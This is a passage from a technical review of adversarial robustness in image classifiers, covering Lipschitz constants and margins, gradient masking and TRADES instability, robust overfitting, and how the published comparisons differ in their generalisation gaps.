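A NeurIPS reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper listed several of these rows, called the results unpersuasive and asked for an explanation. In their reply, Yang and colleagues defended the paper's main contribution as the conceptual point that accuracy and robustness are compatible in principle, but they did not discuss the rows. The reviewer kept the original rating. In the published paper, they acknowledge diminishing returns, since raising β keeps lowering the constant but sometimes reduces test accuracy. That fits the MNIST case but does not explain the other two.

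### Why the constant alone predicts poorly

Part of the MNIST exception comes from mistakes on clean images. A smooth network can give an image and its neighbours the same wrong label, and adversarial accuracy counts that image as a failure. On the MNIST network, TRADES with β = 6 has a clean accuracy of 97.54%, against 99.31% for adversarial training, and this gap accounts for half of the difference under attack. The other half is boundary error, the share of images that are classified correctly until they are attacked. It is 3.86% for the smoother TRADES network and 2.10% for the adversarially trained one.

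This is possible because robustness depends on the margin relative to the Lipschitz constant. If β = 6 cut the slopes to a third but many margins to less than a third, the safe distances shrank. The penalty seems to have been too heavy for the small network, which reached only 97.50% accuracy on its training images. The larger MNIST network reached 99.61% at the same β and was the most robust of all ten.

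The constant also depends on the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect the network's decisions. Multiplying all the scores of the CIFAR-10 network trained with β = 6 by ten would raise its constant to 130.5. By this measure, it would then be rougher than the network trained with local linearity regularisation (94.68), which is less than half as robust.

This argument requires the constants to come from raw scores, because probabilities add up to 1 and so can't be scaled up tenfold. Yang and colleagues almost certainly measured raw scores, since the published constants are too large for probabilities, whose total change can never exceed 2. The ordinary Restricted ImageNet network has a constant of 32,228.51. To produce that, probabilities would have to change completely within a distance of 0.00006, about one-eightieth of the perturbation radius. But the search moves pixel values in steps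 of 0.001, so its altered images should nearly always be at least that far from the original, where the ratio for probabilities is at most 2,000. Two other networks on that dataset also exceed 2,000. On CIFAR-10 the same reasoning gives a limit of 323, and the ordinary network has 425.71.

Two networks with the same average constant can also differ in how many images are guaranteed to be safe. Suppose every CIFAR-10 image has a margin of 1, so an image is certain to be safe at radius 0.031 if its own constant is below about 32. If a network has a constant of 28 on every image, all of them are safe. A network with a constant of 6 on half of the images and 50 on the other half has the same average, but half of its images have no guarantee.

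Either effect could explain why gradient regularisation does so much worse than TRADES with β = 1 at the same average constant. The gradient-regularised network probably has smaller margins, since it fits its training images less well (94.90% against 99.76%). Yang and colleagues did not publish the margins or the spread of the constants, so we can't tell from their tables which explanation is right.

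### Dividing the margin by the constant

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, make the rescaling argument in general form and conclude that the Lipschitz constant of the score function is uninformative by itself. They study two other quantities. Class stability is the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier changes its answer. This is close to what one wants to know about robustness, but it is hard to compute. Normalised co-stability is the average margin divided by the network's Lipschitz constant. For two classes, with a single score g(x) whose sign gives the answer, the relationship is

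average distance to the boundary ≥ average |g(x)| / L

which is the margin bound for a single score, averaged over inputs. Rescaling g leaves the fraction unchanged.

They tested both quantities on fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to at least 99% training accuracy. They measured class stability by increasing the perturbation radius step by step until the prediction changed. In eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10, both quantities rose with width and followed the same trend as test accuracy. The usual measures based on weight size did not track test accuracy as well.

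This supports the ratio as a measure, but it supports a ranking of defences only indirectly, because the experiments compare networks of different widths, not training methods. The fully connected networks also classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The ratio uses one constant for the whole input space, and that constant can be far larger than the slopes near the data. Dividing each image's margin by a local upper bound, such as *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* computes, would suit the question better.

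Low loss under attack is no substitute for margins either, because average loss does not measure how many images crossed a decision boundary. The two adversarially trained networks in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* could therefore end with almost the same loss but very different accuracies.

### Does a stronger attack change the picture?

All these comparisons assume that the attack finds most of the adversarial examples. Another reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper objected that PGD-10 cannot represent true robustness. They answered by pointing to the multi-targeted attack in their appendix. PGD-10 raises the loss against the correct label, whereas this attack takes each wrong class in turn and raises

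score of that class − score of the correct class

for 20 steps of size ε/10. An image counts as robust only if every one of these searches fails. With ten classes, the attack takes about 200 steps per image instead of ten. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| | PGD-10 (%) | Multi-targeted (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local linearity regularisation | 22.05 | 14.58 | 7.47 |
| Gradient regularisation | 21.32 | 19.15 | 2.17 |
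| Adversarial training | 43.51 | 42.11 | 1.40 |
| Label-only, λ = 2 | 41.75 | 40.06 | 1.69 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 43.66 | 42.22 | 1.44 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 46.63 | 44.53 | 2.10 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 48.58 | 46.05 | 2.53 |

Under the stronger attack, local linearity regularisation loses a third of its adversarial accuracy and falls behind gradient regularisation, which is the smoother of the two. This removes one small mismatch between smoothness and robustness. The order of the seven robust networks does not change, and TRADES with β = 6 still leads adversarial training, though by 3.9 points instead of 5.1.

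The three larger exceptions also hold under the stronger attack. TRADES with β = 1 keeps its lead over gradient regularisation on CIFAR-10 (42.22% against 19.15%) and on Restricted ImageNet (79.46% against 60.61%). On the small MNIST network, TRADES with β = 6 still trails adversarial training (93.54% against 97.23%). Adversarial training's 97.23% is slightly above its 97.21% under PGD-10, so the stronger attack must have failed on at least two images where PGD-10 succeeded.

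After reading the appendix, the reviewer agreed that the attack was strong enough but still considered the paper borderline because it said little about generalisation. The meta-review of Yang and colleagues' paper praised the theory and experiments and noted that the reviewers had criticised the paper's particular way of implementing smoothness.

### Gradient masking

The multi-targeted attack and PGD-10 both follow gradients, so both can fail under gradient masking. Qin and colleagues found this problem, also called gradient obfuscation, after training with too few inner steps.

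Very large scores can also cause it. Suppose a network's margin on an image is 12 and someone multiplies all the scores by ten. The wrong classes now have probabilities of about e⁻¹²⁰ or less, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then also zero, so PGD never moves and the image counts as robust. The multi-targeted attack avoids this problem because it works on differences between scores. It can still fail if the loss is so jagged that the gradient at one point poorly predicts the loss a short distance away.

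AutoAttack, the four-part test by Croce and Hein, covers both problems. Two parts are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. One raises the cross-entropy, and the other raises a ratio of score differences that stays the same when the scores are rescaled. The third part, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's outputs, so misleading gradients cannot affect it. An attack with full access to a network should do better than one that uses only its outputs, so if Square Attack does better than PGD, the network is probably masking its gradients.

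### When TRADES looks more robust than it is

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that TRADES can produce such networks by accident. They trained ResNet-18 networks at a radius of 8/255, mostly on CIFAR-100. Two runs with β = 3 differed only in their random seed:

| | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | Square Attack (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
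|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular run | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable run | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

Anyone who relied on PGD-10 would choose the unstable network, although it is only about half as robust as the other. Plots of the unstable network's loss around an image also showed a very rugged surface.

To find out when this happens, Li and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of settings. They called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD-10 was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. At a learning rate of 0.1, the number of unstable runs out of ten was:

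| | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| β = 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| β = 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lower learning rate made no difference at β = 1 but helped at β = 3, where all ten runs with batches of 128 were unstable at a rate of 0.05 and none were at 0.01. The number of classes also mattered. With β = 1 and batches of 256, only one run in six was unstable on CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes as CIFAR-100. Reducing the learning rate during training did not prevent instability at β = 1, where all three such runs on CIFAR-100 were unstable, with average accuracies of 28.80% under PGD-10 and 4.82% under AutoAttack.

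Accuracy under PGD-10 hardly moves when a run becomes unstable, so Li and colleagues monitored whether the attack had finished its work. For an attacked image x′ within ε of x, they computed the first-order stationary condition:

ε · Σⱼ |∂loss/∂x′ⱼ| − (x′ − x) · ∇loss(x′)

The first term is the largest increase in loss that a linear approximation with this gradient allows within the ball, and the second is the increase that the same approximation gives for the change from x to x′. The difference is zero if every pixel value with a non-zero gradient is already at the limit of its range in the direction that increases the loss. A large difference means that the attack stopped at a point from which the loss still appears to rise. In unstable runs, the difference jumped sharply as accuracy on attacked training images moved close to accuracy on clean ones. In some epochs, accuracy was higher on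 the attacked images, so the perturbations were helping the network.

Li and colleagues suspect that the divergence term causes the instability. Neither that term nor the attack that increases it uses the label, so the network may learn to resist that particular attack. In one unstable run, the gradient of the divergence term spiked when the instability began, while the gradient of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady.

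Some runs recovered without help after a large weight update that briefly lowered clean training accuracy. The proposed repair imitates this by adding Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of an epoch if the stationary condition exceeded a threshold after the previous one. The trainer also never selects a checkpoint above the threshold. With the seeds that had produced unstable networks, the repair raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99%, about the same as in regular runs (20.09%). Accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 27.63% to 24.50%, as expected if the earlier figure was inflated.

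These findings matter for the two exceptions that involve TRADES with β = 1, the riskiest setting Li and colleagues tested. Yang and colleagues also used small batches, with 64 images on CIFAR-10 and 128 on Restricted ImageNet. But their datasets have only nine or ten classes, and on CIFAR-10 their learning rate was a tenth of Li and colleagues' default and they didn't use momentum, which enlarges each step. Both of their attacks need gradients, so they could not have reliably detected this kind of masking.

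If the Restricted ImageNet network was masking its gradients, that would explain its high constant of 2,144.66, and its true robustness would be lower than 79%. A better attack would have to lower its robust accuracy by 19 points more than the gradient-regularised network's to reverse its lead. A loss of that size is conceivable, since Li and colleagues' unstable CIFAR-100 run lost 18 points between PGD-10 and AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 the lead is 23 points and instability was rare, so the CIFAR-10 exception is probably real.

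## How large are the generalisation gaps, and when in training do they open?

On CIFAR-10, the robust networks in the comparison by Yang and colleagues have adversarial generalisation gaps of 36 to 50 percentage points. On Restricted ImageNet the gaps are 5 to 8 points, and on MNIST they are about 3 points at most. In experiments that follow networks through training, the gap keeps widening in the late stages, after adversarial test accuracy has peaked.

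### The gaps in the 2020 comparison

These are the clean generalisation gaps, in percentage points:

| | MNIST, CNN1 | MNIST, CNN2 | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.80 | 0.49 | 4.15 | 6.19 | 4.25 |
| Local linearity regularisation | 0.57 | 0.43 | 4.51 | 8.56 | 5.32 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.70 | 0.44 | 8.94 | 14.16 | 2.61 |
| Adversarial training | 0.67 | 0.50 | 2.75 or 5.11 | 16.33 | 5.90 |
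| Label-only, λ = 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 6.90 | 14.79 | 4.06 |
| Label-only, λ = 1 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 6.90 | 15.25 | 3.61 |
| Label-only, λ = 2 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 6.86 | 15.86 | 4.87 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 6.51 | 14.80 | 5.13 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 7.48 | 14.23 | 5.00 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 5.35 | 14.47 | 4.42 |

The adversarial gaps come from the multi-targeted attack for SVHN and from PGD-10 for the other datasets:

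| | MNIST, CNN1 | MNIST, CNN2 | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.43 | 0.00 | −0.46 |
| Local linearity regularisation | 4.42 | 2.28 | 3.47 | 4.50 | 0.22 |
| Gradient regularisation | 3.49 | 2.55 | 2.41 | 3.94 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial training | 2.67 | 1.92 | 14.96 | 49.94 | 8.23 |
| Label-only, λ = 0.5 | 3.16 | 2.27 | 27.26 | 36.26 | 4.57 |
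| Label-only, λ = 1 | 2.95 | 1.73 | 29.19 | 41.31 | 4.67 |
| Label-only, λ = 2 | 2.87 | 1.52 | 29.99 | 43.54 | 6.19 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 2.10 | 1.70 | 29.22 | 44.60 | 6.66 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 | 32.70 | 47.67 | 6.41 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 24.28 | 42.65 | 5.31 |

The size of the generalisation gap depends far more on the dataset than on which robust method is used. Restricted ImageNet has small gaps, but it has five times as many training images as CIFAR-10 and a perturbation radius about one-sixth as large, and either difference could help explain them.

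On CIFAR-10, all seven robust networks label at least 98.9% of the clean training images correctly, so their clean generalisation gaps are almost equal to their clean test errors. The adversarial gap is more informative because accuracy on attacked training images varies a good deal between methods.

Adversarial training has the largest adversarial gap on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, but the smallest of the seven robust networks on SVHN. Its SVHN figures are the least certain. The two adversarially trained SVHN networks have clean gaps of 2.75 and 5.11 points, but almost the same test accuracy under the multi-targeted attack (49.47% and 49.22%). Apparently, one network's clean gap can be nearly twice another's with no visible effect on test robustness.

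On CIFAR-10, switching to the stronger multi-targeted attack changes the adversarial gaps only slightly. The gap falls from 49.94 to 48.99 points for adversarial training and from 36.26 to 32.92 for label-only robust self-training with λ = 0.5, and rises from 42.65 to 43.40 for TRADES with β = 6. Adversarial training still has the largest gap, but it is now only about one point larger than that of TRADES with β = 3.

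### Recovering accuracy on the training images

Adding each gap to the adversarial test accuracy gives these figures for CIFAR-10 under PGD-10:

| | Attacked training images (%) | Attacked test images (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local linearity regularisation | 26.55 | 22.05 | 4.50 |
| Gradient regularisation | 25.26 | 21.32 | 3.94 |
| Adversarial training | 93.45 | 43.51 | 49.94 |
| Label-only, λ = 0.5 | 75.84 | 39.58 | 36.26 |
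| Label-only, λ = 1 | 82.20 | 40.89 | 41.31 |
| Label-only, λ = 2 | 85.29 | 41.75 | 43.54 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.26 | 43.66 | 44.60 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 94.30 | 46.63 | 47.67 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 91.23 | 48.58 | 42.65 |

On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network fails on 6.55% of training images and 56.49% of test images under PGD-10 attack. The gap between the two rates accounts for nearly nine-tenths of its test failures. On Restricted ImageNet, where the rates are 9.52% and 17.75%, the gap accounts for slightly less than half.

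With λ = 0.5, label-only robust self-training has a generalisation gap 13.7 points smaller than adversarial training's, but only because the network fits the training set less well. Its accuracy is 17.6 points lower on attacked training images and also 3.9 points lower on attacked test images, so the smaller gap is no advantage. Its lower starting learning rate on CIFAR-10 and the smaller adversarial share of its loss may have contributed to the weaker fit.

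TRADES with β = 6 has a generalisation gap 7.3 points smaller than that of adversarial training. Lower accuracy on attacked training images accounts for 2.2 points of the reduction, and higher accuracy on attacked test images accounts for the other 5.1. With β = 1, almost the whole reduction comes from lower accuracy on attacked training images.

### Do the less robust methods generalise better?

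Yang and colleagues write that ordinary training, gradient regularisation and local linearity regularisation "generalize much better" than the robust methods. For gradient regularisation, this is mostly untrue of the clean gaps. Its clean gap on CIFAR-10 is 14.16 points, almost the same as the 14.23 for TRADES with β = 3, although its clean training accuracy is lower (94.90% against 99.78%). On SVHN it has the largest clean gap of all ten networks. Its clean gap is the smallest only on Restricted ImageNet.

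On CIFAR-10, gradient and local linearity regularisation have small adversarial gaps mostly because they are weakly robust even on the training images. MNIST is a better test because both methods are fairly robust there, and they have the two largest adversarial gaps on both MNIST networks. On Restricted ImageNet, gradient regularisation is moderately robust and still has a small gap, with an adversarial accuracy of 62.33% on the training images and 62.14% on the test images.

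### When the adversarial gap opens

The tables describe each network at a single point in training, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured robustness throughout training. They trained a Wide ResNet adversarially on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at a radius of 8/255, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error (100% minus adversarial accuracy) fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut. By the end it had risen to 51.4%, while the error on attacked training images kept falling, a pattern they called robust overfitting.

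This is surprising because it rarely happens in ordinary training. People usually train image classifiers for as long as is practical, since clean test accuracy tends to improve or hold steady even after the network has memorised the training set.

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern in every setting they tried. The table shows their errors converted to accuracies. "Best" is the checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) with the highest adversarial test accuracy, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

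| | Radius | Adversarial, best (%) | Adversarial, final (%) | Fall (points) | Clean, best to final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, adversarial training | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 | 89.8 to 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 | 86.1 to 86.6 |
| CIFAR-10, single-step adversarial training | 8/255 | 46.3 | 40.2 | 6.1 | 86.4 to 87.6 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 8/255 | 55.0 | 49.4 | 5.6 | 84.1 to 85.0 |
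| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 52.7 to 54.1 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 | 63.0 to 49.5 |

Except on ImageNet, clean accuracy rose slightly while adversarial accuracy fell, so someone who watched only clean accuracy would have kept training. The ImageNet figures are less reliable because Rice and colleagues continued training a network that another group had already trained, and its adversarial accuracy varied by about 9 points (one standard deviation) over the last five epochs. When they limited the straight-line distance between the original and altered images instead of the change per pixel, adversarial accuracy fell by between 1.2 points (on SVHN) and 31.8 points (on ImageNet).

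Robust overfitting is hard to notice from the training set because the network really does withstand attacks on its training images. The loss of robustness shows up only on new images. Catastrophic overfitting, the sudden failure of single-step training, is easier to detect because a stronger attack on the training images reveals it.

The timing of robust overfitting depends on the learning rate. Using a smaller network, Rice and colleagues tried making the first learning-rate cut at epoch 60, 70, 80 or 90. Robust overfitting followed the cut in each case, and the best robust error stayed between 46.7% and 47.4%. Lowering the rate gradually gave smoother curves but did not prevent robust overfitting, and the best checkpoints were worse than with a sudden cut. On SVHN, robust overfitting began before any cut. Rice and colleagues suggest that the starting rate of 0.01 was already low enough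 for this to happen.

At every network width Rice and colleagues tried, the final network was clearly less robust on test data than the best checkpoint from the same training run. Wider networks, like longer training, fit the training data better, but the best checkpoint became more robust as width increased. The loss of robustness by the end of training is therefore not simply due to the network being too large.

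The decline also appears under AutoAttack, a stronger attack than PGD, so it does not depend on PGD's particular weaknesses. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 model using TRADES with β = 6. Its accuracy under AutoAttack peaked around the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 75, and then fell.

### Adversarial training and TRADES at their best

Stopping time also affects which method looks better. The original TRADES paper describes training for 100 epochs, with learning-rate cuts at epochs 75 and 90, but Rice and colleagues found that the public code stops at epoch 76, one epoch after the first cut. When they ran all 100 epochs, the checkpoint just after that cut was the best. The published TRADES robust error of 43.4% therefore benefited from early stopping.

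They then ran TRADES for longer, with the learning-rate schedule from their adversarial training runs. Its robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end. Part of this rise may come from a change of attack. Their own version of PGD was slightly stronger than the one in the TRADES code and gave a robust error of 45.0% at the best checkpoint. Their full results compare the 50.6% with this figure.

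Adversarial training, stopped at its best checkpoint, had a robust error of 42.3% under the TRADES code's attack and 43.2% under the stronger one. Both errors were 1.8 points lower than the TRADES network's, but at the end of training TRADES was ahead by 0.8 points.

This reversal does not appear in Wang and colleagues' MART experiments, where TRADES led adversarial training by just under 4 points at both the best and the last checkpoint. The best TRADES networks were fairly close, at 55.0% adversarial accuracy for Rice and colleagues and 56.4% for Wang and colleagues, but the best adversarially trained networks were further apart, at 56.8% and 52.7% respectively. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how well plain adversarial training can do. Rice and colleagues show that it can match TRADES when trained well and stopped at the right point, but they do not show that it usually does.

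### Which checkpoint did Yang and colleagues measure?

Yang and colleagues do not say which checkpoint they evaluated, but it was probably the last one. They give a fixed number of epochs for each dataset and mention neither a validation set nor a rule for choosing a checkpoint. On CIFAR-10 they trained for 120 epochs and first cut the learning rate at epoch 40, leaving 80 epochs in which robust overfitting could develop. Overfitting may have started even earlier, because their learning rate began at 0.01 or below, as it did in the SVHN experiment where the decline preceded the first cut. The adversarially trained network's 93.45% accuracy on attacked training images also suggests that it was evaluated late in training.

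If so, the CIFAR-10 gaps of 36 to 50 points were measured on networks that had already lost some test robustness. Earlier checkpoints would probably have had higher adversarial accuracy on the test set and lower adversarial accuracy on the training set.

The ranking might also be different at the best checkpoints. At the end of training, TRADES with β = 6 leads adversarial training by 5.1 points under PGD-10. At the best checkpoints, the lead would have been about 2.5 points if both had declined as much as in Rice and colleagues' experiments (8.2 points for adversarial training and 5.6 for TRADES), or 4.9 points with the declines that Wang and colleagues measured (3.4 and 3.2). TRADES with β = 6 would stay ahead either way, but the 0.15-point lead of TRADES with β = 1 could easily reverse.

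The effect is harder to guess for label-only robust self-training. Its networks fit the attacked training images less well, so they may have been at an earlier stage of robust overfitting when training ended. A comparison at a fixed epoch reflects both the quality of each loss and how fast the network overfits.

### A comparison from 2025

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from a different group than TRADES, compared 13 training methods on seven datasets, using 229 networks. It mainly concerns robustness to random noise, but it also reports adversarial generalisation gaps under 20-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, the group trained each network for 100 epochs, with learning-rate cuts at epochs 75 and 90. All the adversarial methods used ten attack steps at a radius of 8/255.

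The results for a ResNet-18 were as follows. The figures for attacked training images are again the sum of gap and test accuracy.

| | Clean test (%) | Attacked training images (%) | Attacked test images (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.83 | 74.48 | 49.46 | 25.02 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 63.00 | 48.43 | 14.57 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 83.34 | 69.27 | 53.15 | 16.12 |
| MART, λ = 5 | 82.26 | 71.24 | 53.84 | 17.40 |
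| Clean logit pairing | 81.47 | 68.66 | 53.34 | 15.32 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 73.98 | 62.52 | 54.08 | 8.44 |

Clean logit pairing and adversarial logit pairing both penalise the squared distance between clean and perturbed outputs. The first adds this penalty to the clean loss, and the second adds it to the adversarial loss.

Adversarial training again has a larger gap than TRADES. The difference is 8.9 points here and was 7.3 in the 2020 comparison. But here more than half of the difference (5.2 points) comes from TRADES fitting the attacked training images less well, and the other 3.7 points come from its better test accuracy.

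The gaps in *PRBench* are much smaller than those of Yang and colleagues, and several differences in design could explain this. *PRBench* used a smaller network and strong weight decay. Its schedule also leaves only 25 epochs after the first learning-rate cut, compared with 80 for Yang and colleagues, so robust overfitting had less time to develop.

KL-PGD combines the attack from TRADES with the ordinary adversarial training loss. Changing only the attack cut the generalisation gap by more than 10 points. Test accuracy under attack fell by one point, while clean accuracy rose by 3.7 points. The smaller gap again reflects a weaker fit to attacked training images.

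The benchmark also reports a gap under random noise within the same radius, which is 6.2 points for ordinary training, 11.4 for adversarial training and 10.3 for TRADES. Such noise rarely changes a robust network's prediction, so this gap should be close to the clean one. It must include images the network gets wrong without noise, because on the test images it classifies correctly, the adversarially trained network keeps its prediction under 99.63% of the noise samples, too many for an 11-point gap. The three methods rank in the same order as they did by clean gap on CIFAR-10 in 2020.

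Adversarial training has the largest generalisation gap in the table. To explain this, *PRBench* proposes an upper bound on the generalisation error that can shrink when a penalty keeps clean and perturbed outputs close. The proof covers the adversarial loss with a squared-distance penalty, as in adversarial logit pairing. TRADES uses a different loss and penalty, so the argument applies to it only by analogy.

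The pattern mostly holds for transformers, a newer type of network that the benchmark first pre-trained and then trained on CIFAR-10 with each method:

| | Parameters (millions) | Adversarial training: test accuracy (%) | Adversarial training: gap | TRADES: test accuracy (%) | TRADES: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 5 | 46.57 | 7.31 | 47.81 | 7.35 |
| DeiT-Small | 22 | 43.74 | 41.25 | 50.15 | 18.14 |
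| ViT-Small | 22 | 40.55 | 39.58 | 46.07 | 18.71 |
| ViT-Base | 86 | 44.70 | 35.82 | 51.04 | 10.87 |
| ViT-Large | 307 | 45.24 | 51.55 | 49.71 | 34.97 |

The test accuracies here are measured under 20-step PGD. TRADES has a smaller gap than adversarial training in four of the five networks and the same gap in DeiT-Tiny, the smallest network. With adversarial training, DeiT-Tiny and ViT-Large correctly classify nearly the same share of test images under attack, but their gaps are 7 and 52 points. ViT-Large is correct under attack on 97% of the training images and DeiT-Tiny on 54%, so almost all of ViT-Large's extra robustness is limited to the images it was trained on.

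## Do the gaps come from the data or from the training?

A network that withstands attacks on its training images but not on new ones may have had too few images to learn from. Or there may have been enough images, but training produced the wrong network among the many that fit them. Both explanations require that a better network exists, which Yang and colleagues tried to establish by measuring how far apart the classes lie.

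### How far apart are the classes?

A dataset is r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, where distance is again the largest difference in any single pixel value. An attacker who can move each image by less than r therefore cannot turn images from two classes into the same picture.

| | Radius ε | Closest training pair | Closest test-training pair | Closest training pair ÷ 2ε |
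|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

Each pair consists of two images with different labels. On CIFAR-10, the two images in even the closest training pair differ by 0.212 in some colour value, or 54 of the 255 steps. Yang and colleagues left out a handful of images. Three came from SVHN, including one picture that appears twice, labelled once as a one and once as a five. In Restricted ImageNet, three photographs appear under both the cat and dog labels, and two more training images were very noisy.

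### Why separated classes allow a robust classifier

For r-separated classes, Yang and colleagues prove that some classifier is correct everywhere within r of every image. They construct it from distances. The score for class i is

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r

and the classifier picks the class with the lowest score. The proof has three steps.

1. An image of class y has a score of 0 for its own class. Its score for any other class is at least 2, because the other classes are at least 2r away.
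2. By the triangle inequality, moving the image by a distance s changes its distance to any class by at most s. Each score therefore changes by at most s/r, which makes the Lipschitz constant 1/r.
3. Within a distance r, the score for class y rises to at most 1 and the others fall to no less than 1. Class y keeps the lowest score, and a tie is possible only at a distance of exactly r.

If the CIFAR-10 classes really are 0.212 apart, r is 0.106. After an attack of size 0.031, an image is still within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.181 from any other.

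A classifier built from distances might be impossible for a neural network to imitate. To rule this out, Yang and colleagues trained standard networks on data that included the test images, using the label-only loss with λ = 2:

| | Clean accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.99 | 99.98 |
| SVHN | 100.00 | 99.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.00 | 99.99 |

When the test images were left out of training, the same loss and architecture gave 83.87% and 41.75% on CIFAR-10. The run that included them shows that a network of this size can represent a function that is accurate and withstands the attack on all these images. But because that network was trained on the test images and their labels, the result doesn't show whether a network could learn such a function from the training images alone. Large networks can also fit randomly labelled images perfectly, as Raghunathan and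 colleagues note.

### What the measurements leave open

The theorem concerns every image that could occur in each class, while the measurements cover only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that close pairs must at least be rare. The test data give this some support. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lies within 0.062 of a differently labelled training image, so images that close probably make up less than 0.03% of the source from which the test images were drawn. But adding images to a sample can shrink the smallest distance and never increase it, and the classifier in the proof needs the distance to the complete class.

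Replacing the complete class with the training images gives a nearest-neighbour classifier. This can misclassify new images, because a test image may be 0.22 from the nearest training image of another class and further from the nearest one of its own. A NeurIPS reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper also objected that this classifier would need all the training data every time someone used it. Yang and colleagues replied that they meant it as theory, not for deployment.

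A control experiment in their appendix weakens the inference further. When they gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the closest differently labelled training pair was still 0.125 apart, and the closest test-training pair 0.098. Both distances exceed 2ε (0.062), so by the theorem some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust on the randomly labelled training images, although nobody could predict the random label of a new image. Yang and colleagues emphasise that the real labels give a larger minimum distance, but the average distance from a test image to its nearest differently labelled training image is almost the same, at 0.479 with the real labels and 0.475 with random ones.

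Separation is easy under this distance because two images count as far apart if even one of their 3,072 values differs a lot. Yang and colleagues also cite work based on optimal transport that puts the lowest possible robust error on standard datasets at zero. This is hardly independent evidence, since on a finite sample that error is zero exactly when no two images with different labels lie within 2ε of each other.

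The datasets are curated, too. The same reviewer pointed out that real photographs have varied lighting and objects that block one another, and doubted that any real classes are well separated. Yang and colleagues warn that focusing on curated benchmarks may create a false sense of security.

### A case where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues (2019) built a task in which any highly accurate classifier must be easy to attack. As Yang and colleagues describe it, each input has one strong feature that equals the label (+1 or −1), except for occasional flips. The many other features are weak, each following a normal distribution whose mean is slightly above zero for one label and slightly below zero for the other.

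Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time and there are 3,000 weak features with means of ±0.05 and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that averages the weak features is right 99.7% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.1 can move their average from 0.05 to −0.05, which cuts accuracy to 0.3%. Moving each weak feature by only 0.05 removes all its information about the label, so no classifier can exceed 95% under attack.

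Yang and colleagues reply that this distribution is not r-separated, because normal distributions are unbounded and the strong feature sometimes flips. They add that the result requires a perturbation of at least 2r, whereas ordinary attacks on images use radii far below r.

The reply uses r for two different quantities. In the constructed task, 2r is the distance between the class averages on a single weak feature (0.1 in the example). In the image measurements, 2r is the distance between the closest images with different labels. If we drew 50,000 inputs from the example and measured them as Yang and colleagues measured CIFAR-10, the closest pair with different labels would be about 3.8 apart, or 19 times 2ε. The sample would easily pass the separation test, even though robust accuracy on new inputs cannot exceed 95%.

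Real images may not behave like the constructed task. Raghunathan and colleagues give a simpler reason to expect that a robust and accurate classifier exists. People cannot see perturbations this small, so a person who recognises the original image also recognises the altered one. This argument does not depend on distances between images and is probably the better one. It also leaves open whether a network can learn to do the same from 50,000 examples.

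### Robustness can need more examples

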